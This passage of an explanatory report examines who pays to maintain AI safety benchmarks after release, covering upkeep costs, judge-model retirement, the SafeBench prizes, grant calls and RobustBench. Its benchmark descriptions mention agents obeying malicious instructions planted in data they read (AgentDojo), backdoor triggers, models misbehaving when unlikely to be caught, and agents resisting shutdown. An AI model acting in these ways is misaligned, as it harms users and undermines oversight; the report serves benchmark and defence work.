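# Funding for maintaining AI safety benchmarks after their release

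## What keeping a safety benchmark in use involves and costs

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems on harmful, unreliable or unsafe behaviour. Companies, universities, charities and governments build them, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk. Once a benchmark is built and released, it needs upkeep, meaning all the work that keeps it usable, for as long as anyone wants to trust its scores.

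A hypothetical safety benchmark consists of a scoring rule and 500 requests such as "Write a text message that looks as if it comes from a bank, so that the person who gets it sends me her password." The rule gives a model one point for declining a request and nothing for complying, so a model that declines 450 requests scores 90%.

Software called an evaluation harness sends the benchmark's five hundred requests to a model and scores the replies. It usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Grading is difficult because a model can apologise, decline, and then supply the message anyway as an "example of what to avoid". Many benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and grades it. The scores then go on a leaderboard, a public table that someone must host and update as new models appear.

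So a working benchmark has several parts (items, harness, judge, table), and they go out of date at different speeds and for different reasons.

### The upkeep jobs

Hosting the items, code and leaderboard is the cheapest of the jobs, and for most benchmarks it costs very little. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a benchmark for models' resistance to deliberately altered inputs, lists prices in its maintenance plan. GitHub hosts the website and code for free, and the 24 gigabytes of stored models fit into a storage plan at $2 a month. A text-only benchmark needs far less storage. Some safety benchmarks also need a person to read and answer requests for access, because they contain material that should not be open to everyone.

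The second job is to run the benchmark on each major new model and add the results to the table. If the harness still works, this takes little staff time, and the cost is mostly computing. Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that costs can reach $1,000 to $10,000 per model, particularly when testers run an evaluation for longer or repeat it to be surer of the result (reported in Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

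Maintenance also involves fixing errors that users report, such as an item with a wrong answer or scoring code that rejects a right one. The best recent measurement of such errors comes from outside safety. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for coding agents (models that carry out a series of actions with software tools). Before release, its makers had put the tasks through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts at cheating, but within months users had more than 50 defect reports open. The audit found 28 tasks that needed repair, and in 57% of those the written instructions and the scoring code did not match. On five tasks, agents had often been producing correct solutions that were marked as failures, and their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than half after repairs centred on the scoring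 code.

The repairs barely changed the overall ranking of the 19 agents (the rank correlation between old and new versions was 0.958), but individual scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places. An uncorrected safety benchmark is therefore good enough for a reader who only wants to know which model is safer, but not for a company or regulator that has set a threshold, such as "declines at least 95% of the time".

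Correcting errors mainly takes staff time, and AI tools have only partly changed that. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to find defects and draft repairs, and human maintainers decided what to accept. Of the tasks the agents flagged, 57% were on the final list of repairs, and the agents caught 71% of the tasks on that list. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents helped draw up the list. Each correction also adds computing costs, because the maintainers must run the models again to keep old and new scores comparable.

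Maintainers refresh a benchmark, replacing exposed or uninformative items with new ones, for two reasons. One is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which makes the model's score misleading. A model that has seen the fake bank message and the approved refusal may decline that request but comply with a slightly different one. The other is saturation, when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Pillay cites GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark released in 2018 that researchers considered solved a year later.

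Some maintainers refresh their benchmarks on a schedule. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, cites intervals from a week to half a year and recommends a small editorial board with a lead, a safety chair and a data steward. The work requires time from people who can write good items, and in dangerous subjects it can also be expensive. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

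These changes require numbered versions. Otherwise two papers can report scores that aren't comparable under the same benchmark name. Buchanan and colleagues want each release to be a numbered dataset with a public record of what changed. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a multilingual benchmark, gives an example of such rules. A single panel of judge models produces all the scores within a version, and old scores stay on the leaderboard permanently, unchanged and labelled with their version. This clerical work is cheap, but someone has to do it for every release.

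Maintainers cannot schedule the replacement of a judge model, because the company that runs it decides when to retire it. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods, originally used judges built on an OpenAI engine called Curie, and they stopped working when OpenAI shut Curie down. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained replacements on an openly available model and explained why in its release notes, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*. A larger case is due at the end of 2026, when any benchmark that still depends on Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, will need another scorer. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto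 standard for automated toxicity measurement, including in the evaluation of language models.

Replacing a judge with a newer one can change what a benchmark measures. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Newer releases in the MiniMax family were not robustly better judges than the ones before them, and among Qwen3 judges of increasing size, only the smallest step up brought a robust gain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes that maintainers test a new judge on a frozen set of sample replies from the same field before it grades anything that matters. If the new judge only shifts the scores up or down, they can calibrate. If it ranks the replies in a different order, they must rescore the old results, and if it can no longer tell good replies from bad, they should withhold the scores.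 The testing takes staff time and the rescoring takes computing, though the rescoring takes much less if someone kept the models' original replies.

The last job is adapting to interface drift, which means changes in model APIs, software libraries or ways of using models that break a benchmark or alter its scores. Some of this drift is routine. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 broke after release because a software package, an API or a web page changed. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks on good practice, calls for developers to check at least once a year that their code still runs.

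Upkeep becomes a larger job when people start using models differently. A chatbot that receives the bank-message request can only write text. An agent with access to an email account could send the message to a thousand people, and a scoring rule that checks for a polite refusal would miss what the agent did. To test the agent, the maintainers need a simulated mailbox, a record of the agent's actions, and new rules about what counts as failure. They also need to choose how long the agent may work, which affects the score. Buchanan and colleagues ran one model, GPT 5.4, inside two different agent programs and found a gap of about 20 percentage points, most of which disappeared when they extended the time limit. Upkeep on this scale is close to building a new benchmark, and the cost is similar.

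### A cost model

A simple formula puts most of these jobs together:

total cost = building cost + years × (hosting + new models per year × cost per run + staff)

Suppose a benchmark costs $100,000 to build (all figures here are invented). Hosting costs $2,000 a year. The maintainers test 20 new models a year at $500 each, which adds $10,000. An engineer who costs $120,000 a year spends a fifth of her time on the benchmark, which adds $24,000. Upkeep then costs $36,000 a year, two thirds of it for the engineer's time. Over three years, that comes to $108,000, slightly more than the benchmark cost to build.

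The formula leaves out two irregular costs. If a fifth of the items need replacing each year, and new items cost as much as the old ones did, replacements add $20,000 a year. If a judge model is retired at the end of the third year and no replies were stored for regrading, running all 60 models again costs $30,000, assuming their makers still offer them.

It also treats the yearly cost as constant, which may be optimistic. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmarks lose value as models improve, so upkeep is a permanent expense, and that each new round of items costs more than the last because fewer experts can write questions that the best models fail. The claim about rising costs rests on an assumed cost curve, and it fits tests of advanced knowledge better than tests of refusal, since writing another request for help with bank fraud doesn't require rare expertise.

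The cost per run has changed more than any other number in the formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of AI performance has dropped dramatically. It also reports that a run of one coding benchmark can cost thousands of dollars on some models.

Testing agents is a large part of why benchmarks are expensive to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists several examples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, once each. A single run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, costs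 about $9,500 per run. None of these is a safety benchmark, but safety tests that give agents long tasks will have similar costs.

The table puts those prices into the invented example, leaving the hosting, the 20 models and the engineer as they were.

| Cost of one run | Source of the figure | Upkeep per year | Upkeep over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | invented | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| $2,829 | most expensive GAIA run | $82,580 | $247,740 |
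| $4,000 | the invented $500 run, repeated eight times | $106,000 | $318,000 |
| $9,500 | full PaperBench run | $216,000 | $648,000 |

The engineer's share of the total falls from two thirds in the top row to about a ninth in the bottom row. Free computing credits from a funder would therefore do little for a benchmark of single questions and answers, where the main need is an engineer's time, but would solve most of the problem for an agent benchmark.

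The table includes repeated runs because agents' results vary from one run to the next. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a test on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard's team has paused evaluating new models to work on reliability.

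Maintainers can save money on older benchmarks by using less computing to run them. Researchers have cut the computing for static question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the largest reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even the larger reduction suits safety work badly, because a test that looks for rare failures needs many items. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand requests, a sample of a hundred will probably contain no failures.

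New runs depend on time and access to models as well as money. Axios reported in the same July article that some testers now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, and that they often share one access point with a cap on use. Soaring computing costs were also among the main complaints. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". This loose estimate covers much more than one benchmark.

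### Why nobody is the natural payer

A cost of $36,000 a year is trivial compared with what AI companies spend on training, but no particular person or organisation has a good reason to be the one who pays it.

A public leaderboard is what economists call a public good. An additional reader costs nothing, and charging for access would defeat the purpose of publishing it. Maintaining it therefore creates a free-rider problem, because a regulator, a journalist, a rival laboratory and a hospital choosing a chatbot all benefit from an up-to-date leaderboard, but each does best if someone else maintains it.

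AI developers are the obvious candidates to pay for maintenance because they have both the money and the models. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research told Pillay that developers sometimes cover the cost of running outside tests, but not the far greater cost of developing them. Hobbhahn thinks developers should pay for all of it because they create the risk, and he objects to having philanthropists "effectively subsidize billion dollar companies". But he acknowledges that developers are better off when tests find fewer problems. Outside testers already depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios. Having developers pay the maintainer's salary would do little to reduce that dependence.

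Some businesses sell evaluation instead. *The Price of Progress* cites Artificial Analysis, a private firm with enough capital to test many models, and notes that it shares only part of its information with the public. Firms that fund their testing this way withhold some results so that they can sell them.

The free-rider account needs one correction, because many people do pay to run benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer paying for a set of tests, an academic group paying to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each paying again, with almost none of the detailed output made available for the next team to use. The field pays for testing several times over but underfunds the shared work of repairing the tests and keeping a common record.

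Universities build many of the benchmarks, and academics advance their careers by publishing new ones but can rarely publish fixes to old ones. Eriksson and colleagues trace part of the poor documentation of benchmark datasets to the low status of dataset work in machine learning, where researchers get credit for new models. Upkeep has even lower status. The audit of Terminal-Bench became a paper because the repairs were numerous enough to yield a finding, but few maintainers can publish the annual check that the code still runs. The student who wrote the harness and understands its oddities also often graduates and takes a job before the first serious batch of error reports arrives.

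### What authors must say about maintenance

Academic publishers have clear leverage over benchmark creators when deciding whether to accept their work. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), an influential proposal for standard documentation, lists seven questions about maintenance for creators to answer before they distribute a dataset, but none is about who will pay for it. Four cover who will support, host and maintain the dataset, how to contact that person, whether there is a list of errors, and whether, how often and by whom the dataset will be updated. The other three cover limits on keeping personal data, what will happen to old versions, and how outsiders can contribute.

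Some answers give little detail. *XLRS-Bench* (2025) and *OmniEarth-Bench* (2025), which present benchmarks of how well models interpret observations of the Earth, answer six of these questions in identical words. Both say that the authors will "support, host, and maintain the datasets" and that "future updates (if any)" will appear on the website. Neither gives a budget or says how long the support will last. These two papers show that an author can complete the form without making a plan, though they cannot show how common this is.

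NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for datasets and benchmarks, and it has moved away from requiring maintenance plans. NeurIPS (2024) required authors to submit a "hosting, licensing, and maintenance plan" with new datasets and to provide the necessary maintenance. NeurIPS (2025) left that item out of its call and set stricter rules on data hosting, reviewer access and machine-readable descriptions. An early version of the hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) included a maintenance plan among the fields for authors to fill in "where relevant". The later version dropped it and requires a shorter set of fields, on matters such as biases, limitations, sensitive information and social impact. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) presents the shorter set as a way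 to make datasets more transparent, comparable and reusable.

One argument for the change is that reviewers can check whether a file downloads but cannot check a promise about the next five years. Yet the newer rules secure little beyond storage. The call from NeurIPS (2026) says that new datasets should remain available long-term, but a dataset can stay on a hosting site for a decade without anyone correcting an item or testing a new model on it. The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) tell reviewers of new benchmarks to consider whether another team could re-run the test from the paper, and whether the authors have dealt adequately with saturation. The mandatory checks for those submissions cover anonymity, code and data documentation, but not who will maintain the benchmark after the conference. In its three calls from 2024 to 2026, NeurIPS neither offers authors money for upkeep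 nor asks how they will fund it.

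## What the SafeBench prizes and grants for new benchmarks pay for

Charities and foundations already pay for safety benchmarks, but usually through one-off funding, meaning a prize or fixed-term grant that ends at or soon after a benchmark's release. For example, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran the SafeBench competition from March 2024 to April 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000 in prize money, and eight of the nearly 100 submissions won.

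### What the SafeBench judges rewarded

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *$250K in Prizes* (2024) promised three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Benchmarks released after the competition opened were eligible, even if their makers had already published a paper about them. The four categories were robustness (staying reliable under attack or in very unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected abilities), alignment (getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify), and safety applications (using machine learning against wider risks). The judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Mark Greaves of the funding programme AI2050, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Dan Hendrycks of CAIS.

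The SafeBench prizes had six criteria, according to *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public directory of funding opportunities. An entry had to assess safety clearly, measure something on which progress would be beneficial, make fine distinctions, be easy to evaluate, have a suitable level of difficulty, and come with code. None of these criteria concerns upkeep, but two affect it. A harder test takes longer to saturate, and working code gives a future maintainer a starting point. However, the judges could only assess difficulty against the models that existed in early 2025.

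CAIS also required entrants to put their code and data on GitHub, with case-by-case exceptions for dangerous material. This covers hosting, the cheapest part of upkeep. In the announcement, CAIS referred entrants to separate terms for more detail on eligibility but did not mention a maintenance period or a later payment for benchmarks that still worked after a year.

A winning team could choose to spend its prize on upkeep. In the invented example from the cost model, where upkeep costs $36,000 a year, a first prize would last about 17 months and a second prize less than seven. If each run cost as much as a full PaperBench run, a first prize would last less than three months. The people who built the benchmark might also reasonably want to keep the money. BioLP-bench, which won a second prize, has one author, but Cybench, which won a first prize, has 27, so an equal split would give each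 of them about $1,850.

The eight winners need very different kinds of upkeep. The table's descriptions come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025) and its longer account of the results. The last column is an inference from each benchmark's design.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Upkeep it probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions | Harder tasks as models improve |
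| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in data they read (97 tasks, 629 security test cases) | New attacks, since developers learn to block the old ones |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How easily an attacker can plant hidden triggers in a model (8 attacks, 6 model architectures) | New architectures and attacks, with the computing to test them |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications, all publicly catalogued | Newer flaws, once explanations of the old ones enter training data |
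| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images | New tricks |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a model's internals reveal that it misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught (324 pairs of models) | Storage for hundreds of models, and newer models to replace them |
| SAD | $20,000 | Whether models know what they are and what situation they are in (over 13,000 questions) | Fresh text from each new model, to test whether it recognises its own writing |
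| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols | New protocols, if the old ones enter training data |

Maintaining CVE-Bench requires a security specialist who can turn newly discovered flaws into safe, working exercises. BackdoorLLM mainly needs computing power, and Poser needs hosting for its models. CAIS ranked the entries by quality, so the size of a prize does not depend on what the winning benchmark would cost to maintain.

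### Who maintained AgentDojo and Cybench

The US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, adopted both AgentDojo and Cybench. These two benchmarks are therefore unusually likely to have received attention after release, so they are a poor guide to what happened to the other six.

AgentDojo puts an agent in a simulated workplace, bank or travel-booking service and gives it an ordinary job, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An attacker has planted other instructions in the data the agent reads, such as sending a payment to a particular account. The scoring code checks the simulated bank account to see what the agent did, so AgentDojo has no judge model for its maintainers to replace.

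AgentDojo's developers have to maintain its tasks and attacks, and the US institute did much of this work for them. It fixed bugs, removed low-quality tasks, and added attacks in which the agent leaks large amounts of data. It also built a new environment where the agent can use a command line. The data-leak attacks and most of the bug fixes went into the original AgentDojo code, so later users benefited from work that the US government had paid for.

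The institute needed a better test for its own use, and that determined how much it shared. The US and UK institutes also developed stronger attacks together but have not released them, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a second version of the benchmark. (Inspect Evals is a shared collection of benchmarks that run on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.) There are good reasons to keep effective attacks private, but doing so leaves the public version weaker than the one governments have used.

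The second version also shows why moving a benchmark to new software takes more than copying the tasks. The Inspect Evals team ran two models that already had scores on AgentDojo's leaderboard and compared the results.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, original leaderboard | Attacks that succeeded, Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.69% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.31% | 8.5% |

Claude's scores on the original leaderboard and in the newer Inspect version are close, but GPT-4o's differ by 16 percentage points, far more than the reported margin of error of 1.5 points. GPT-4o is about six and a half times as vulnerable as Claude on the original leaderboard and less than four times as vulnerable in the newer version. The Inspect Evals documentation lists some differences that could matter, including how Inspect handles the agent and its tool calls and the use of a single fixed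 version for all tasks, but it does not trace the gap to any of them. Someone would have to find the cause before anyone could put scores from the two versions in the same table. A prize for a new benchmark doesn't cover that work, which is slow and unpublishable.

For Cybench, the problem is that not every website publishing its scores keeps them up to date. Its tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which security professionals break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench's website has a leaderboard that records how many tasks each model solves, with and without hints, and how long the first human team took to solve the hardest of those tasks. Other organisations also publish Cybench scores, including TakeOverBench, a website that tracks results on tests relevant to an AI takeover. In April 2026 the highest Cybench score on TakeOverBench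 was 55%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a note that there had been no update for six months.

By then the figure was out of date. Anthropic had measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over 30 attempts at each task. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 100%, over ten attempts per task, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated. Some of the gap between 55% and 100% may come from differences in the software around the models or in the number of attempts. Still, anyone relying on the tracker would have thought the best models failed almost half of these tasks, when the newest ones were solving all of them.

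Adding the missing scores would correct that impression, but Cybench would still need harder tasks to be useful again for comparing the strongest models. Those tasks could be expensive. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp gave Axios for serious unpublished software flaws, a $50,000 first prize would buy only one of the cheaper ones.

The dated events in the two benchmarks' later history are few:

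| Date | Benchmark | Event | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | AgentDojo | Leaderboard result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AgentDojo project |
| 16 June 2025 | AgentDojo | New runs of two models | Inspect Evals |
| 27 October 2025 | AgentDojo | Software package last updated (version 0.1.35) | AgentDojo project |
| 16 February 2026 | AgentDojo | Move to a new version-numbering scheme | Inspect Evals |
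| 2026 | Cybench | Scores of 100% for two models | Anthropic |

These dates come from published documentation, test results and a package listing, not from the projects' code histories, so the table may miss later repairs. The October 2025 date comes from DepScope's *agentdojo*, an automated rating of the software package, which gives it 10 out of 25 points for maintenance and counts about 3,900 downloads a week. An update could be anything from a major repair to a corrected typo, and the February 2026 entry is purely clerical.

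Despite those gaps, much of the upkeep clearly came from organisations that wanted to use the benchmarks and had their own budgets. The winning teams may have spent prize money on upkeep too, but the work by the US institute, Inspect Evals and Anthropic didn't depend on that money. Neither benchmark needed the prize to attract users. The US and UK institutes used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before CAIS announced the winners.

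### What a larger grant covers

Cybench had also received one-off funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023, and later named Cybench among the benchmarks from that call that governments were using to test new models.

In a second call for applications, open until April 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. The largest would be 20 times the whole SafeBench prize fund. Unlike a prize, a team also receives grant money before the work is finished, so it can use the money to hire people. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to start a new organisation, though companies had to meet a higher standard.

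The call covered new benchmarks for dangerous abilities in AI agents, research into how to evaluate models well, and better access and software for outside testers. A proposal for a new benchmark had to show that its tasks were very difficult, tested agents, and were relevant to a global catastrophe. It also had to show that a high score would reflect real ability and that the team would follow good scientific practice. Using Inspect or another common framework was a bonus.

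Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some work that overlaps with maintenance. Applicants could propose to move existing high-quality benchmarks to Inspect, make uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, or measure models' performance on them more rigorously. A team could have used such a grant to make an old benchmark usable again. But these are all one-time projects, and the call for proposals included no terms for routine maintenance or for renewing a grant once a benchmark was in use.

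The criteria suggest that Open Philanthropy was trying to fund benchmarks that would last. It wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer, so that models would not master them quickly. This is a sensible way to reduce the need for new items, but it is hard to predict how long the tasks will stay difficult. In its call, Open Philanthropy gave Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark and noted that its hardest tasks take people days. Roughly a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving all of them.

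Upkeep need not add much to the cost of grants of this size. Three years of it would add about 2% to a $5 million grant at the invented example's $36,000 a year, or 13% at PaperBench prices. But for the smallest grants, which are $200,000, three years of upkeep at PaperBench prices would cost more than three times the grant itself. PaperBench prices are probably the better guide, since the call only covered benchmarks for agents.

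Time limits maintenance more than money does here. Applicants could have included maintenance in their budgets, but a team that spends 18 months of a two-year grant building its benchmark has six months left to maintain it. After that, the team needs a new funder or a new project. Coefficient Giving has closed the second call to new applications and lists the November 2023 one as "on hiatus". Open Philanthropy invited people whose ideas didn't fit the second call to apply to its broader programmes in AI governance and technical safety, but the team would have been competing there with proposals for new research.

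### A $15,000 budget

At the other end of the scale, the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, a small American charity, has posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where people describe projects and donors pledge money to them. The foundation wants to build an open benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models resist manipulation and agents accept being shut down. It plans to test 8 to 12 leading models and publish all the code and results. To stay neutral, it takes no money from the companies whose models it tests.

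| Item | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models through their APIs | $9,000 | 60% |
| Researcher time: analysis, checking the scoring rules, publication, codebase maintenance | $4,500 | 30% |
| Publication and publicity | $1,500 | 10% |

This proposal illustrates the problem, but a single proposal from a new organisation doesn't show what is typical. Unlike the terms of SafeBench and the Open Philanthropy call, it mentions maintenance, but the $4,500 for it also has to cover three other jobs. At the $120,000 salary from the cost model, $4,500 pays for about two weeks of an engineer's time. If that time were split equally among the four jobs, two and a half days would go to maintaining the code.

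The money for API use covers one round of testing, at $750 to $1,125 per model. Keeping the table up to date with 20 new models a year would cost $15,000 to $22,500, at least as much as the entire budget. The foundation lists changes to model APIs among the main risks to the project. It also notes that even if the project falls short, other researchers could extend what it releases, which leaves later upkeep to whoever is interested enough to do it.

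Even this modest amount was hard to raise. In August 2026 the foundation reported about $1,900 in donations in the previous 12 months. It was still waiting for decisions from two funders of AI safety work, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Manifund page was still collecting pledges, which donors would get back if the project missed its minimum goal.

### Why funders pay once

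In its account of the SafeBench results, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that "metrics drive the ML field", so good measures of safety should lead to progress on safety. CAIS has not explained why it prefers to fund benchmarks with a prize, but there are at least three good reasons for paying only once, based on how these schemes work.

A prize lets a funder try many ideas cheaply. CAIS spent $250,000, about $2,500 per submission, and paid only for the eight it liked best. Nobody knew in advance which approaches would work, and CAIS was particularly pleased with unconventional entries such as Poser and SAD. The same $250,000 could have maintained two benchmarks for three years at $36,000 a year each.

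The low price, however, leaves out some of what other people paid to build the entries. Cybench already had Open Philanthropy's support, and the unsuccessful teams covered their own costs. Some of the benchmarks may also have existed without SafeBench, since the rules admitted papers that researchers might have written anyway. And the argument for trying many ideas applies before anyone knows which are good. Once the judges have picked eight out of nearly a hundred, a funder has a much shorter list of benchmarks to consider maintaining.

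A finished benchmark is also easier to judge than a promise to maintain one. Judges can read the paper, run the code and examine the tasks, but, like conference reviewers, they can't check whether promised maintenance will happen. A funder could instead reward a year of maintenance after it was done, as CAIS rewarded benchmarks that already existed, and could check the work from public records of corrected items, new scores and numbered releases. The main drawback is that maintainers would have to cover the costs until then, which is easier for a university than for a student.

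The third reason is that a one-off award limits the funder's commitment. Philanthropic budgets change, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) depended on a sponsor. It had previously announced a similar competition, offering between $100,000 and $500,000 for safety benchmark ideas, with entries due by August 2023. That competition was cancelled before it finished, and the commenter who reported this under CAIS's announcement thought it had lost its funding. No existing benchmark stopped working as a result. If CAIS had been paying the maintainers of eight leaderboards, the same cut would have left all eight without support.

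This is an advantage for the funder, though a commitment to upkeep can have an end date too. A two-year maintenance grant is no riskier for the funder than a two-year grant for building something new. It could also include a review, so that funding stops if the benchmark has saturated or nobody uses it. Some researchers would rather replace such benchmarks than repair them. Without any commitment, users pay for whichever parts of the upkeep they need. CAIS hoped that academic and industry researchers would adopt the winning benchmarks more widely. Wider adoption brings more error reports, requests for new models and incompatible versions, but the prize money doesn't increase to cover the extra work.

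## RobustBench, run by volunteer academics

RobustBench, which has a storage bill of $2 a month, has had a public leaderboard since 2020. The benchmark tests image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". A small group of academics in Germany, Switzerland and the United States set it up and expected researchers who wanted a place on the leaderboard to do part of the work.

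### What the score means

An attacker can often fool a classifier by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, RobustBench lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. The ordinary classifier on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

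Computing the exact figure is impractical for large networks, so researchers attack the model and count the pictures it still gets right. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures the model still gets right after the earlier attacks.

The *RobustBench* paper describes a published defence whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The RobustBench team then reduced it to 7.4% by running one of AutoAttack's four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one. By then the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked.

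Earlier attempts to track defences had trouble staying up to date. Two NeurIPS competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines, so they could only capture the best defences at the time. The website RobustML collected claims about defences and relied on outsiders to test them, but they didn't do so often enough to keep the site current. RobustBench still welcomes outside tests, but it can add a new entry without waiting for someone to design one.

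### How a model gets onto the leaderboard

A researcher who wants to add a classifier to RobustBench must have a public paper describing the method. She downloads RobustBench's code and runs the standard test, which attacks her model and writes its accuracy on altered and unaltered pictures to a file. She adds the paper's title, authors and other details, then opens an issue (a public request on the code-hosting site GitHub) using a template for new models.

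According to the *RobustBench* instructions for contributors, a researcher can also send a pull request (a proposed code change) that lets others download her model automatically. To keep the model private, she can instead email it to the maintainers, who will list its score without sharing the file.

The maintainers then rerun the test. They will list a score without having the model, but only temporarily and labeled "unverified", and they may remove it if the submitter never sends the model. Submitters therefore pay for the first evaluation, and the maintainers' research groups pay for the second.

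| Step | Who does it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model and write the paper | Submitter | Submitter's employer or grant |
| Run the standard test | Submitter | Submitter's employer or grant |
| Repeat the test | Maintainers | Their research groups, which already have the computers |
| Review the request and update the table | Maintainers | Their employers, or their own free time |
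| Host the website and code | GitHub | GitHub, which offers this free |
| Store the public models | Google Drive | Maintainers, at $2 a month in 2021 |

The repeat test uses more computing than anything else the maintainers do. In 2021, testing one CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. The team counted this as no extra cost because the processors were already available. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one run would cost about $24 and 20 runs a year about $470. The hypothetical benchmark in the cost model spends $10,000 on the same number of runs.

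That estimate is probably low for newer entries. Larger models take longer to test. More robust ones do too, because AutoAttack stops working on a picture once it finds a change that fools the model.

### Why upkeep costs so little

The main saving comes from testing downloadable models. A model file from 2020 can't be altered or withdrawn by a company, so its old score still describes it, and the maintainers don't need to retest old entries on a schedule. RobustBench's code also includes automatic tests that check whether each stored model still reaches its recorded accuracy on unaltered pictures.

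RobustBench mostly avoids several of the upkeep jobs that other benchmarks face. It has no judge model to replace, because grading only means comparing the model's label with the correct one. It also has no secret items to protect. The CIFAR-10 pictures are public, and AutoAttack works out new changes to them for each model, so developers have no fixed list of attacks to memorise. A dishonest submitter could still train on the test pictures, though having to publish a paper and hand over the model makes that riskier.

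The maintainers haven't needed to switch to harder pictures so far. In late 2020 the best robust accuracy on the *RobustBench* leaderboard for CIFAR-10 was 65.87%. By August 2025 it was 73.71%, from a model published in 2024. That model labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so researchers still have a gap of about 20 percentage points to work on.

RobustBench still needed some repairs. The team found that different versions of two software libraries could shift accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points on ImageNet, a larger set of images, so they specified which versions to use. In May 2022 the maintainers corrected how the code resized some ImageNet images, which swapped the top two entries on that leaderboard. Automatic downloads from Google Drive have also caused trouble, and the maintainers advise users on the project's front page to install the newest code if they have problems.

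### What the design leaves out

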